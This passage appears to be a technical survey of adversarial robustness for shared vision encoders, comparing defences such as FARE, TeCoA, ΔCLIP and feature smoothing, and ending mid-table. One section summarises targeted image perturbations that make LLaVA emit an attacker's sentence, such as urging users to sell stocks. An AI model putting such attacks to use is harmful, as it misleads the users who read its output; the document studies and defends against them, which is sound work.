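TeCoA scores higher on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. FARE's small lead in the average at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM. That task has two labels, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50%, and even undefended CLIP does little better on clean images. Without PCAM, both encoders average about 31%. FARE was the better replacement in 2024 because it reduced clean accuracy less, not because it resisted attacks better.

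The averages also don't show how little protection some clients get. Under attack, classifiers built on either encoder correctly label about three quarters of STL-10's images, but identify the car model in no more than 13% of car images. Traffic signs, like car models, often differ in small details, so the company should not expect as much protection as on STL-10.

### Making LLaVA write the attacker's sentence

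Schlarmann and colleagues also tested an attack that could do more harm than lowering a caption's score. It perturbs an image until LLaVA outputs an exact sentence, such as one telling the user to sell their stocks or visit a link. They tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attack succeeded all 150 times with the original CLIP and never with TeCoA or FARE trained at that size.

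This resistance does not extend to much larger perturbations. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, ran a similar attack at 16/255 that succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 27% against TeCoA. The evidence at 8/255 conflicts. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded only 1.7% of the time against FARE, but Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that most such attacks worked. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps instead of 5,000, which may explain part of the difference, since Schlarmann and colleagues found 500 steps far less effective than 10,000. Malik and colleagues had also retrained FARE for larger images.

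A targeted attack that fails can still make the model's output worse, so a low success rate partly reflects how often the model writes something else that is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, LLaVA with FARE never produced the attacker's sentence, but its captions scored 80.4 on average, compared with 106.8 for clean images from the same dataset. With TeCoA, the average was 65.2.

### Improving the replacement

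Later fine-tuning methods have tried to combine the strengths of TeCoA and FARE. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of CLIP side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and the other with FARE's. An extra term in each loss keeps the copies' outputs on clean images similar. The finished encoder, CARE, is a running average of the two copies' weights.

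CARE classified 47.1% of ImageNet images correctly at 4/255, more than TeCoA, and averaged 34.5% on the other 13 tasks. PCAM does not explain the lead this time, because CARE also averages 34.5% without it. The improvement is smaller in LLaVA, where CARE averages 64.6 on clean images and 27.4 at 4/255 over the four tasks, against 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues probably reused the 2024 FARE scores, since the scores in their comparison match them to the decimal. If so, the one-point difference at 4/255 could come from attacking a different random sample of 500 images.

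Other work varies the training data or the parts of the encoder that are updated. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNet with captioned images from the web and penalises large shifts in the feature vectors, as FARE does. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) concentrates on the encoder's early layers. Its best version averaged 57.2% accuracy under small perturbations, against 48.2% for TeCoA, and kept more clean accuracy.

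Methods that fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet tend to reach similar robust accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) reports average robust accuracies across 16 datasets of 30.2% for TeCoA, 32.7% for FARE and 33.0% for TGA-ZSR, which adds guidance from the text encoder to TeCoA's approach.

### Making the text encoder robust too

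A client that uses CLIP to classify images writes the text labels itself, so an attacker rarely controls them. Image search and content filters may take text from strangers, and changing a character or two can mislead them. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's objective to the text encoder. Its method, LEAF, keeps the vector of an altered sentence close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered one.

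The attack used in training has to be fast. For each sentence, LEAF puts a space at 50 random positions in turn and finds the position where this moves the vector most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector most. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the resulting encoder was almost as robust.

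LEAF also rules out edits that create new English words, such as changing "cat" to "car", because the vector should change when the meaning does. Without this rule, the text encoder learned to ignore real differences between labels, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% with FARE alone to 65.5%.

With FARE's image encoder and the original text encoder, CLIP sorted 44.5% of news articles into the right topic when an attacker could change one character. Switching to LEAF's text encoder raised this to 63.2%, but slightly lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, from 47.6% to 46.0%. In a search test with two changed characters, the share of queries for which the correct image came first rose from 30.7% to 40.2%.

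A provider can train the two encoders separately because each stays close enough to its original that their vectors still match. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that alter an image and a text together.

Training FARE on larger versions of CLIP brought little benefit. An encoder about twice the size got 48.4% on ImageNet at 2/255. A still larger one got 41.8%, possibly because it was trained with smaller batches. The short fine-tuning, rather than size, may be limiting these encoders.

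### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a new CLIP encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on captioned web images. For each batch, an attack perturbed the images so that they matched the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the right ones. To save computation, training began with small images and two-step attacks, then moved on to larger images and stronger attacks. The encoder processed about 5.8 billion images, over 2,000 times as many as in FARE's two passes over ImageNet. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, an expense that makes sense for a provider but not for most clients.

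At 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 35.4% for FARE in the same tests. On car models, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE 12.7%. On clean images, ΔCLIP was about as accurate as ordinary CLIP or better on most tasks. In LLaVA, it averaged 79.4 on clean images and 62.9 at 4/255 over the same four tasks as before, while FARE averaged 65.5 and 30.9.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes TeCoA and FARE overfit to its images. That fits the results on cars. It would also explain why ΔCLIP did worse than FARE on satellite images (5.0% against 11.1%), if such images are rare among captioned web pictures. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the FARE encoder and takes larger images, so not all of its lead comes from the training method.

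ΔCLIP does not imitate the original encoder, so its feature vectors are laid out differently, and any head that an existing client trained on CLIP's vectors would give meaningless answers. A zero-shot client only has to run its label texts through ΔCLIP's text encoder, and the traffic-sign company can retrain its small head quickly. LLaVA needs much more work because its projection layer and language model have to learn the new vectors, which is why Wang and colleagues retrained it.

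A linear conversion might spare some clients this work. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested AdvXL encoders, an earlier family with large-scale adversarial pre-training. They fitted a matrix W so that W f(x) resembled CLIP's vector for the same image. The largest AdvXL encoders kept their robustness after the conversion, at least for perturbations of 1/255. Smaller encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet lost much of theirs. The researchers ran this test to choose encoders for a retrained LLaVA, but a provider could perhaps use the same conversion to serve clients whose heads expect CLIP's vectors.

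### Which encoder leads now?

Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) provide the broadest recent comparison in LLaVA. They ran two attacks at 8/255, both with full knowledge of the weights. The single attack takes 100 steps to move the output away from one correct caption or answer. The ensemble attack uses several correct captions or answers, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and percentages of correct answers.

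| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: single attack | Captions: ensemble | Answers: clean | Answers: single attack | Answers: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
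| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

The single attack is too weak to be a good test. It leaves even undefended CLIP with 12.5% of answers correct, and FARE's caption score is three times as high under the single attack as under the ensemble.

Among encoders built into LLaVA with ordinary training, AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of the last encoder in the table, had the best average caption score under the ensemble attack, at 44.2. Its clean captions were about as good as CLIP's. On one of the two captioning tasks, the attack still cut its score by more than half, from 122.7 to 57.2.

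AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the FARE encoder, so its lead does not come from a larger network. Some of the lead may come from the rest of LLaVA, which Malik, Naseer and Khan trained around the new encoder. They conclude that adversarial pre-training on images and text together matters more than scale alone. The comparison with ViT-B/16 is weak evidence for this, because that encoder is small and was trained only on ImageNet. AdvXL-G is a more informative comparison. It is larger than AdvXLCLIP-L and had similar pre-training, but was then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, and it did worse on every measure. Narrow fine-tuning seems to harm encoders even after broad adversarial pre-training.

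Clients can add some protection with their own adversarial training, but in tests by Malik, Naseer and Khan it helped only when the encoder was already robust. When they also trained LLaVA's projection layer and language model on adversarial examples, leaving AdvXLCLIP-L frozen, the ensemble scores rose to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for answers. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the clean caption score fell to 54.8 after the same training, and both ensemble scores were zero.

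This comparison does not include ΔCLIP, so its place in the ranking is unclear. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ΔCLIP scored 76.4 on COCO captioning at 8/255, well above the 57.2 that AdvXLCLIP-H scored here. But FARE also scored much higher in their tests, 30.4 instead of 17.9, which suggests that their attack was weaker or that the FARE versions differ in robustness.

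## Can a provider smooth the encoder once for all its clients?

Adversarial training doesn't prove that an encoder is robust, but randomized smoothing can certify robustness even for networks as large as CLIP. Its drawbacks are that ordinary encoders handle noise badly and that certifying each image takes thousands of encoder runs. A provider could try to solve both problems once for all its clients by making the encoder tolerate noise and then smoothing the feature vector.

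### A denoiser in front of an unmodified network

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser in front of a trained classifier and smoothed the two together, so the usual certificate applies to the pair. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, so that the classifier recognises most of the noisy copies of the image. Earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation instead, and stronger attacks defeated them.

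On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A denoiser trained with access to the classifier's weights raised this to 33%, and one trained without that access, on stand-in models, raised it to 31%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. Training a denoiser to preserve the classifier's label gave higher certified accuracy than training it only to restore the pixels, though it left strange artefacts in the images.

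Salman and colleagues also certified images on four commercial vision services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image. With noise of 0.25 and an error probability of 0.001, 100 copies can't certify a radius above about 0.38, even if they all get the same label.

Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at size 0.5 rose to 71.1%. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, against 88.6% for the classifier alone. They ran the diffusion model for one step per copy, because the usual many-step process adds realistic details that were not in the original. Results were weak under heavy noise, with certified accuracy of 13.1% at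 size 3, below several earlier methods. They suspect that added details are the cause here too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, added a local smoothing step after denoising and reported raising the best certified accuracy at size 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

Denoised images still differ from the clean ones a classifier learned from, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) aims to reduce this mismatch. Carlini and colleagues found that fine-tuning one CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy at size 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. A client with a frozen encoder could likewise train its head on denoised images, though it might gain less.

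Denoisers also work in front of a shared encoder. *Beyond Classification* (2025) places a diffusion model before a vision encoder and tests heads for tasks other than classification. Certifying each photograph still takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each ImageNet image and report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image on one data-centre GPU. If each copy takes that long, one certificate would take about four hours.

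### What a pre-trained encoder adds

A good encoder might make smoothing work better even without a denoiser. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) tested this with CLIP in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. They trained classifiers on noisy images, either from scratch or on top of CLIP, and smoothed them using 10,000 noisy copies of each test image. The table gives their results on STL-10. Their average radius includes only correctly classified images, so the last column converts it to the usual ACR, which counts misclassified images as zero.

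| Classifier | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothed | Average radius, correct images | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 75.5% | 61.0% | 0.625 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, frozen, linear head | 98.5% | 39.0% | 0.815 | 0.32 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 61.2% | 1.482 | 0.91 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained encoder enlarges certified radii without sacrificing clean accuracy. This is true relative to another smoothed classifier. They smoothed the ResNet with noise of 0.25, then chose a noise level for CLIP that kept accuracy at least as high, so the encoder's advantage appears as a larger radius. But smoothing lowers the fine-tuned encoder's own accuracy by 36 percentage points. The gains were also smaller elsewhere, such as on CIFAR-10, where the average radius of correctly classified images rose only from 0.518 to 0.593.

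The frozen-encoder case matters most for a service, and there the encoder did worse than a small network trained from scratch on both smoothed accuracy and ACR. Clients who cannot retrain the encoder therefore depend on the provider to make it robust to noise.

### Smoothing vectors instead of labels

A provider can combine the feature vectors of an input's noisy copies into one stable vector and limit how far that vector can move. It cannot do ordinary smoothing without the client's classification head, because ordinary smoothing counts votes for labels.

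*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gave an early certificate of this kind for outputs such as vectors, images and bounding boxes. The method returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs. It then finds a radius r around this centre large enough that more than half of the outputs would still fall inside after any allowed attack. With noise of 0.5 and a perturbation of 0.25, the ball of radius r must hold about 73% of the original image's noisy outputs. The smallest ball for the attacked image also holds at least half of that image's outputs, so the two balls must overlap, and the centre can move by at most 2r.

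Finding the exact centre is usually too slow, and the standard approximation loosens the limit to 3r. For cosine distance, which doesn't obey the ordinary triangle inequality, the limit becomes 10r. The default settings use 10,000 copies to find the centre and a million to certify it.

Averaging the vectors is simpler. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) shows that the average over Gaussian noise has a bounded Lipschitz constant, about 0.8/σ for vectors of length 1. This holds for any encoder, including those with attention layers, which have no finite constant of their own. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) derives a certificate for heads that compare such an average with one typical vector per class. However, if the noisy copies' vectors point in many directions, they largely cancel out, and the average is stable but carries little information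 about the image.

### A limit on the change in direction

*Feature-Space Smoothing*, by Xia, Ding and colleagues, builds a certificate for large public encoders on the same kind of average. The encoder's vectors are first scaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder f̂ then averages the vectors of many noisy copies of x. The provider also computes a Gaussian robustness score,

S(x) = ½ × (1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

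A score of 1 means that noise never changes the vector. If the noisy vectors are on average perpendicular to the original one, the score is 0.5. The theorem says that

cos(f̂(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1,

as long as Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is larger than ‖δ‖/σ. The reasoning is the same as for votes, because it applies to any average of numbers between 0 and 1 over the noisy copies. In ordinary smoothing that average is the winning label's share, and here it is the score.

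Suppose the score is 0.95, the noise is σ = 0.5 and the perturbation has size 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145. Φ(1.145) is about 0.874, so the cosine similarity is at least 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75. Xia and colleagues define the certified radius of the feature vector as the size of the largest perturbation for which the similarity is guaranteed to be at least 0.5, which here is about 0.49.

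### From the provider's score to the client's radius

A client with a cosine head has one vector t_k of length 1 for each label k and picks the label whose vector is most similar to f(x). Let a_y and a_k be the similarities of f(x) to the winning label y and another label k, and let ρ be the similarity between the two label vectors. The winner keeps its lead over k if the new feature vector's similarity to f(x) is above

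γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

This is the similarity between f(x) and the nearest point on the boundary between the two labels. The client computes γ for every other label, takes the highest, and gets its pixel radius from

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

Suppose the traffic-sign company has trained a cosine head that gives a photograph a similarity of 0.9 to "stop" and 0.1 to "yield", and the two label vectors have a similarity of 0.1. Then γ is about 0.80. With the earlier score of 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × (1.645 − 1.290), or about 0.18.

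If the company uses CLIP's text vectors instead, the margins are much narrower. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to two text vectors, and those vectors have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, γ is 0.987. The score would then have to exceed 0.994 to give any certificate. Radii for matching images to captions are much smaller than those for trained heads for the same reason, since that task also uses text vectors directly.

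### A denoiser before the encoder and a mapper after it

Public encoders score low because they were not trained on heavy noise. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder frozen and add two small networks that can be trained without labels.

The denoiser has about 10 million weights and works on the image. It is trained to restore the pixels and to make the encoder's vector match the clean image's. The mapper works on the encoder's output, adding a correction that brings the noisy vector closer to the clean one. Two further terms in its objective keep the usual mean and spread of each feature and keep the correction near zero when there is no noise. Existing heads and language models should therefore still work with the vectors, which was also the aim of FARE.

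Training used 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes, and the certified tests used 2,500 other images from the same classes. Photographs of traffic signs would probably get lower scores. But the provider computes a new score for each photograph, so unfamiliar images reduce the radii without making the certificates false.

### Certified results

The table gives average radii at σ = 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Both classification columns use the added networks and differ only in how the label is certified.

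| Encoder | Feature radius, encoder alone | Feature radius, with added networks | Classification, feature smoothing | Classification, ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The added networks make a large difference, and feature smoothing roughly matches ordinary smoothing for classification. With CLIP, certified accuracy at perturbation size 0.5 was 72.6% for feature smoothing and 73.3% for ordinary smoothing.

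However, the classification radii are too large to come from the provider's score. In the formula for R, γ cannot be below 0, so R is at most σΦ⁻¹(S), which is only about 0.34 (0.5 × 0.674) more than the feature radius. A label can therefore be certified at size 1.00 only if the image's feature radius is at least 0.66. With CLIP, only 9.2% of images had a feature radius of 0.625 or more, yet 50% had certified labels at size 1.00.

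Xia and colleagues most likely computed the classification score after the head. Their trained head turns each feature vector into another vector of length 1, and noisy copies of a stop sign may be much more similar there than in the encoder's general-purpose output. The resulting certificate is valid, but a client could compute it only by running its own head on all the noisy vectors. So the 0.82 figure does not measure what a client would get from one vector and one score.

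The scores are also estimates from samples. Ordinary smoothing accounts for this by replacing the measured share of votes with a lower confidence bound, but Xia and colleagues don't describe such a step for the scores. A provider could compute a lower bound for them with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, this subtracts about 0.019 from each score. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.931, and the feature radius in the earlier example falls from 0.49 to 0.41.

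### Attacks on LLaVA

Xia and colleagues also put smoothed encoders into LLaVA and attacked them with three methods designed for vision-language models. The attacker had access to the encoder and the added networks, could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and tried to make LLaVA describe a different picture. The table shows accuracy under FOA, which they consider the strongest of the three. They used a language model to judge whether each caption was correct.

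| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Classification: clean | Classification: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 1% | 92.4% | 3.8% |
| CLIP, smoothed | 92% | 65% | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| FARE | 85% | 19% | 93.4% | 24.8% |
| FARE, smoothed | 85% | 43% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| TeCoA | 76% | 21% | 88.2% | 29.0% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 75% | 39% | 88.2% | 58.8% |

Smoothing made every encoder more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and smoothed CLIP did far better than the adversarially trained encoders, FARE and TeCoA, did without smoothing. That comparison puts FARE and TeCoA at a disadvantage, because the attack is at least four times as large as the perturbations used in their training. Smoothed FARE was also at a disadvantage against smoothed CLIP, because it used a denoiser and mapper trained for the ordinary encoder. At 32/255, smoothed FARE overtook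 smoothed CLIP, classifying 48.4% of images correctly compared with 35.2%.

None of these results is certified. The runs averaged only 8 noisy copies, for which Hoeffding's allowance for sampling error is 0.66, so even a perfect score would not prove robustness. At the noise level used, 0.25, CLIP's average feature radius was 0.267. Changing every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 24, roughly 90 times that radius. A certificate for the feature vector also would not cover the text that LLaVA's language model generates from it.

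The attacks may also have been much weaker than the strongest possible. In a separate test of CLIP with the added networks, the APGD attack directly minimised the similarity between clean and attacked vectors. At ℓ2 size 16, only 0.6% of images kept a similarity above 0.5. In the classification test with smoothed CLIP, the LLaVA attacks could make larger changes but still left an average similarity of about 0.6. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two tests used different noise levels and may have compared different outputs of the encoder. Running an attack like APGD against LLaVA's smoothed encoder would be a better test of the 87.2% figure.

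### What the service would save

With ordinary smoothing through a feature interface, the company sends 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph and receives 10,000 vectors. With feature smoothing, it sends the photograph once and receives one vector and one score. CLIP's vectors have 768 entries, so at four bytes per entry, the reply shrinks from about 31 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

The provider still has to run the denoiser, encoder and mapper 10,000 times for each certified photograph. On one GPU, captioning an image with LLaVA took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 seconds with 8 and 4.04 seconds with 64. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. The language model runs only once, which saves computation compared with smoothing the whole of LLaVA, but a client with a small head gains little from this. The provider can train the denoiser and mapper once for all clients,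 but has to smooth each new photograph separately.

A client could reduce traffic by a similar amount by uploading its head. The provider would run the head on the 10,000 vectors and return the vote counts, which would take little extra computation for a head of two small layers. This would work with any kind of head and give the ordinary smoothing results in the table. Feature smoothing is better if the client wants to keep its head and labels private, or needs to use one answer from the provider with several heads.

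### When the client sees only the attacked image

The theorem compares the smoothed vector of an attacked image with the unsmoothed vector of the clean one. A car that receives an altered photograph x′ has no clean vector to compare with. But the theorem holds around any image, so the provider can compute f(x′) and the score at x′. The classifier that applies the head to smoothed vectors is then guaranteed to give the same label to every image closer to x′ than the client's radius R. As with ordinary smoothing, that includes the original if the attacker moved the photograph by less than R.

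It has a weakness that ordinary smoothing lacks. The vector f(x′) comes from the unprotected encoder, whose output a tiny perturbation can push almost anywhere. If an attack makes f(x′) perpendicular to the vectors of its own noisy copies, the score drops to 0.5 and the radius falls to zero. An attacker can easily remove a true certificate this way, though not create a false one. All the certified results above start from clean images, so they don't measure this loss.

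A different use of the same proof avoids the problem. The proof works for similarity to any fixed vector of length 1, so f(x′) is not essential. For each competing label k, the client can use the direction from t_k to t_y. Let m be the smoothed vector's component in that direction:

m = f̂(x′) · (t_y − t_k) / ‖t_y − t_k‖.

The winner then still scores higher than k under every perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹((1 + m)/2), and the client's radius is the smallest of these values over all k. The provider only has to send the averaged vector, without rescaling it to length 1. An attack of size 0.1 can lower the radius by at most 0.1.

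This version can also give larger radii. In the stop-sign example, suppose the averaged vector points the same way as f(x′) and has length 0.9, which matches the score of 0.95. For the trained head, m is 0.54 and the radius is 0.37 instead of 0.18. For the head made from CLIP's text vectors, m is 0.14 and the radius is 0.09, whereas the published formula gave no radius. Xia and colleagues do not test this version. A provider would still have to allow for sampling error, which could greatly reduce a radius as small as 0.09.

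## Does robustness survive when a client adapts the encoder?

Fine-tuning an encoder usually gives higher clean accuracy than training a head on a frozen one, but it can remove the robustness that the provider trained into it. How much survives depends mainly on whether the client trains on adversarial examples and how well the frozen encoder suits the client's images.

### Linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning

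Nern and colleagues adapted each of their two adversarially trained encoders by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, using no adversarial examples in either case. The table also gives the sensitivity score, which is the mean distance an attack moves the feature vector. Attack sizes were again 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

| Encoder | Client's task | Probing: clean | Probing: robust | Probing: score | Fine-tuning: clean | Fine-tuning: robust | Fine-tuning: score |
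|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 | 94.2% | 3.9% | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 56.2% | 2.11 | 95.1% | 40.0% | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 1.05 | 90.1% | 7.5% | 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 15.7 | 98.6% | 38.4% | 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% | 0% | 53.2 | 95.7% | 63.5% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 2.7 | 93.9% | 85.8% | 3.8 |

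Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the robustness, and the score rose ninefold. Ordinary training does not optimize for stable feature vectors, so the encoder loses stability wherever less stable features separate the classes better.

With the ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning kept more robustness than probing did. The scores explain much of this difference. The frozen encoder was unstable on enlarged thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so it had little robustness to lose, and fine-tuning made it more stable on those images. On Intel Image, where the frozen encoder was stable, the two methods kept almost equal robustness.

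The attack size probably matters too. A network can withstand changes of 1/255 and fail at 8/255, so the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 encoder might also have looked fairly robust under the smaller attack.

A client therefore can't use the provider's score to forecast robustness after fine-tuning, and Nern and colleagues found no such relationship.

Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network helped the ImageNet encoder, which reached 73.9% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. But the CIFAR-100 encoder kept only 1.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a well-trained head does not protect the encoder from ordinary fine-tuning.

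### Inherited and newly trained robustness

Clients can instead fine-tune on adversarial examples. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the final robustness comes from the encoder and how much from the client's training. They adapted a robust ImageNet encoder first with ordinary training, where any remaining robustness must come from the encoder, and then with adversarial training.

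On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories, linear probing inherited 87% of its final robustness from the encoder, while full fine-tuning inherited about 1% and had to relearn the rest. Linear probing also ended up more robust on this task, at 54.5% against 49.1% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, linear probing was much less robust, at 37.3% against 59.1%, presumably because the frozen features suited those images less well.

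Hua and colleagues' remedy, RoLI, combines the two methods. The client first trains a linear head on adversarial examples with the encoder frozen, then uses that head as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. A randomly initialised head produces large errors at first, and correcting them can distort the encoder's good features before the head has learned anything useful. Starting with a trained head avoids much of this distortion. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against attacks of size 8/255.

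| Client's task | Adversarial probing | Adversarial fine-tuning, random head | Adversarial fine-tuning, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% / 37.3% | 93.0% / 59.1% | 94.2% / 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% / 25.5% | 74.4% / 35.6% | 76.3% / 37.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 81.8% / 54.5% | 77.4% / 49.1% | 83.8% / 55.4% |
| Bird species | 69.9% / 24.6% | 70.8% / 31.6% | 74.3% / 32.0% |
| Dog breeds | 91.6% / 45.5% | 65.9% / 24.8% | 91.6% / 45.6% |

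RoLI raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points on average, but most of that gain comes from the dog-breed task. On that task, the final classifier does almost exactly as well as the linear probe it started from, so the gain seems to come from leaving the encoder nearly unchanged. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, which the encoder had already been trained on. Without this task, the average gain is 2.6 points in robust accuracy and 3.2 in clean accuracy.

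A client can get some idea in advance of which method suits its task. Across 51 models, adversarial probing tended to match or beat adversarial fine-tuning when ordinary probing came close to ordinary fine-tuning in clean accuracy (correlation 0.90). The traffic-sign company could therefore compare ordinary probing and ordinary fine-tuning before committing to the adversarial versions, which take more compute.

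Inherited robustness may not extend to attacks larger than those the provider trained against. The provider had trained the encoder against attacks of size 4/255. On dog breeds, the linear probe withstood AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, on 73.5% of images at 4/255 but only 30.9% at 8/255. Using RoLI with low-rank adaptation raised the share at 8/255 to 38.4%.

All of this assumes the encoder was robust to begin with. When Hua and colleagues started from an ordinary ImageNet encoder, adversarial linear probing gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. Full fine-tuning did better than the methods that train fewer weights. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on much more data, did not help.

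### Gen-AF, for encoders that are not robust

Most public encoders were not adversarially trained. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, designed Gen-AF for clients that receive such an encoder. They assume the attacker has the public weights but does not know the client's task or the client's retrained weights. In their preliminary tests on traffic signs, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average when only the head was adversarially trained.

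In the first of Gen-AF's two stages, the client trains the encoder and head on perturbed copies of its images, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder so that its weights change slowly. A second term in the loss encourages the distances between the vectors of different clean images to be similar to the distances between the vectors of their perturbed copies. This is meant to preserve the arrangement of images that the encoder learned in pre-training.

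In the second stage, the client tries to recover clean accuracy. It alters the weights of one layer at a time, within a fixed relative limit, and measures how far the adversarial loss can rise. It then freezes all but the layers that matter least for robustness and retrains those layers on clean images.

Gen-AF's published algorithm computes all the perturbed images before training starts. Adversarial training usually recomputes them as the network changes, because an attack on the old weights may miss weaknesses in the new ones. Gen-AF may therefore protect better against attacks prepared on the public encoder than against attacks on the finished classifier.

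When a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet was adapted to STL-10, Gen-AF reached 68.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AdvEncoder, an attack that adds the same perturbation to every image. Gen-AF seems to have improved clean accuracy, since Zhou and colleagues report 62.8% for this encoder after ordinary training. Lei and colleagues describe a drop from 81.99%, but that baseline appears to belong to an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10.

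### What ZePAD's third encoder contributes

Lei and colleagues propose ZePAD, a defence that uses three encoders. Two are public encoders with different self-supervised pre-training, which the client fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The client trains the third itself, on clean local images only. Each encoder has its own head, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the three heads' probabilities.

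The weights depend on confidence. If a head gives its favourite label probability m, its weight is proportional to

m × exp(3(m − 0.5)).

A head with m = 0.9 gets about six times the weight of one with m = 0.5. The idea is that the local encoder will be most confident on clean images and the two adversarially tuned encoders on attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues call this defence "zero-sacrifice" because clean accuracy stays about the same or rises. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy differed from that of an undefended encoder by an average of −0.12 points on STL-10 and +28.19 points on house numbers (SVHN). The next table compares their results with those of Zhou and colleagues. Each figure is an average over ten or eleven kinds of encoder, and the attack is AdvEncoder.

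| Client's task | Undefended baseline for ZePAD: clean | Ordinary training by Zhou and colleagues: clean | ZePAD: clean | Gen-AF: attacked | ZePAD: attacked |
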